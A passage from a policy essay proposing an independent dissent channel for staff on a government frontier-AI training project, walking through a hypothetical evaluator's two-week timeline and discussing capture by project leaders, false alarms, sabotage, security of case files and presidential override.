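When officials share their doubts only in private, the public can remain badly misinformed. POGO's *Stifling Dissent* describes how top American diplomats and military officials told an independent government office, in interviews, about their profound doubts over the war in Afghanistan. The public learned how deep those doubts were in December 2019, when The Washington Post published the interviews.

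### The evaluator's two weeks

Suppose the evaluator works for the NSA and files on Monday, March 1, 2027, and the training run is due to start on March 15. The table compares the channel described above with the urgent-concern procedure, assuming officials use all the time the law allows.

| Date | New channel | Urgent-concern procedure |
|---|---|---|
| March 1 | She files. The office gives her a lawyer, orders the project to preserve the model and test records, and notifies the committees | She files with an inspector general and can tell the committees that she has done so |
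| March 3 | A panel of three starts work, and her manager submits his explanation | The inspector general's staff assess the complaint |
| March 4–9 | The panel reruns her tests with tasks of equal length | Nobody has to rerun the tests |
| March 10 | The panel reports to the board, the evaluator and her manager | The assessment continues |
| March 12 | The board decides whether the run may start | The assessment continues |
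| March 15 | The run starts unless the board has postponed it | The inspector general's 14 days end, and the run starts |
| March 22 | The committees receive the full classified file | The committees receive the complaint if the inspector general found it credible |
| May 11 | The panel's deadline for an unclassified summary | No summary is due |

If she had to wait as long for the director's instructions as the employee in the 2025 case did, she couldn't describe the finding to the committees until November. A decision would come in early July under the Energy Department's standard schedule, or in early September under the NRC's target.

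Six days is a short time for testing, but not an unreasonable one. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack had about six days at OpenAI, and the panel would have a narrower job because the evaluator and her manager already agree on which experiment would help.

If the gap disappeared once the tasks were equally long, her manager would be right and the run would start on time. If it stayed the same size, the board would have good reason to wait. A smaller gap would be harder to judge, because task length would explain some of the behavior but not all of it. The board might then let the run start but forbid the project to use the new model until the team could explain the rest. That decision could still be wrong, but the board would have made it after seeing the evidence.

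### Project leaders could capture it

A project's leaders could weaken the channel without breaking its rules. They could steer staff into endless informal talks, lobby for friendly reviewers or label every difficult filing a management dispute. Fixed terms for board members and a budget that the project doesn't control would help prevent this.

The reviewers' own agency can also come under pressure. In early 2026 the NRC announced a reorganization tied to a presidential order that sets deadlines for licensing reactors, according to POWER's *NRC Launches Major Reorganization as Licensing Deadlines and Reform Workload Intensify* (2026). FedScoop's *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism* reported that a commissioner told senators the agency had lost 510 employees in 16 months and hired 59, and that the White House had proposed cutting funds for the agency's inspector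 general by 24.2 percent. Reviews may stay rigorous, as the agency's chairman promised, but a dissent panel needs experienced people with time to spare, and the agency now has fewer of them.

A small, loyal team might never file a report. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) finds that whistleblower programs for checking whether countries obey AI rules are relatively simple and ready to use. Their effectiveness is unclear, because it depends on how many people are hiding a violation and how loyal they are. Required reports and surprise inspections protect better against a team that agrees to stay quiet.

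### False alarms and sabotage

Most concerns would probably turn out to be mistaken or minor. If staff filed 24 a year, the panel dismissed half after a first reading, and four of the others each delayed a run by a week, the project would lose about a month a year. That delay would matter if a rival were close behind, although restarting a run because of an undetected flaw could easily take longer. The board could publish the number of delays and tighten the standard for delaying a run if the delays brought too little benefit.

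A foreign agent inside the project could also file false concerns to slow it down. The panel could test the claim without working out the agent's motives. NRC panels already leave motives out of their reviews, and both nuclear agencies refuse to reconsider an old issue without significant new information. Hastings-Woodhouse would limit the damage by requiring senior approval for any pause longer than an hour. She also suggests a more cautious alternative where staff could only request a pause and reviewers would have to answer quickly.

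Suspicion of sabotage may do more harm than sabotage itself. Groves spent part of July 1945 looking for evidence against Szilard, and a project director who disliked a warning could do the same to the person who gave it. Counterintelligence officers should be free to investigate, but their inquiry shouldn't stop the technical review, because the flaw may be real even if a spy reported it.

### More people to steal from

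Another 30 or 40 reviewers, lawyers and congressional staff might learn the project's secrets, but few of them would need the model's weights or training methods. The panel could run its tests on the project's own machines, under monitoring, and take nothing away.

The case files would be a greater risk because they would collect the project's worst known flaws in one place, giving a spy who stole them a guide to attacking the model. The office could keep the files on an isolated system and log everyone who opened them. It could also send Congress its findings without the details of how to exploit the flaws, unless the committees asked for them. These precautions would reduce the risk but not remove it. Keeping no record of the flaws would give spies less to steal, but it would also make the project much more likely to repeat them.

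### A president who ignores the findings

Congress could give the board binding authority, but the president might replace its members. In June 2025 President Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, although its commissioners serve fixed terms by law. A president could also argue, and the courts might agree, that no board may veto a military project because the Constitution makes the president commander in chief.

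Congress has more leverage when it controls the money. It could forbid the project to spend anything on a very large training run unless the board approved the run or the president overruled the board in a written order. The project would have to send that order and the panel's report to the committees before the run began. A determined president could still sign the order, but lawmakers could then cut off funds for the next run, and the president could not later claim that nobody had passed on the warning.
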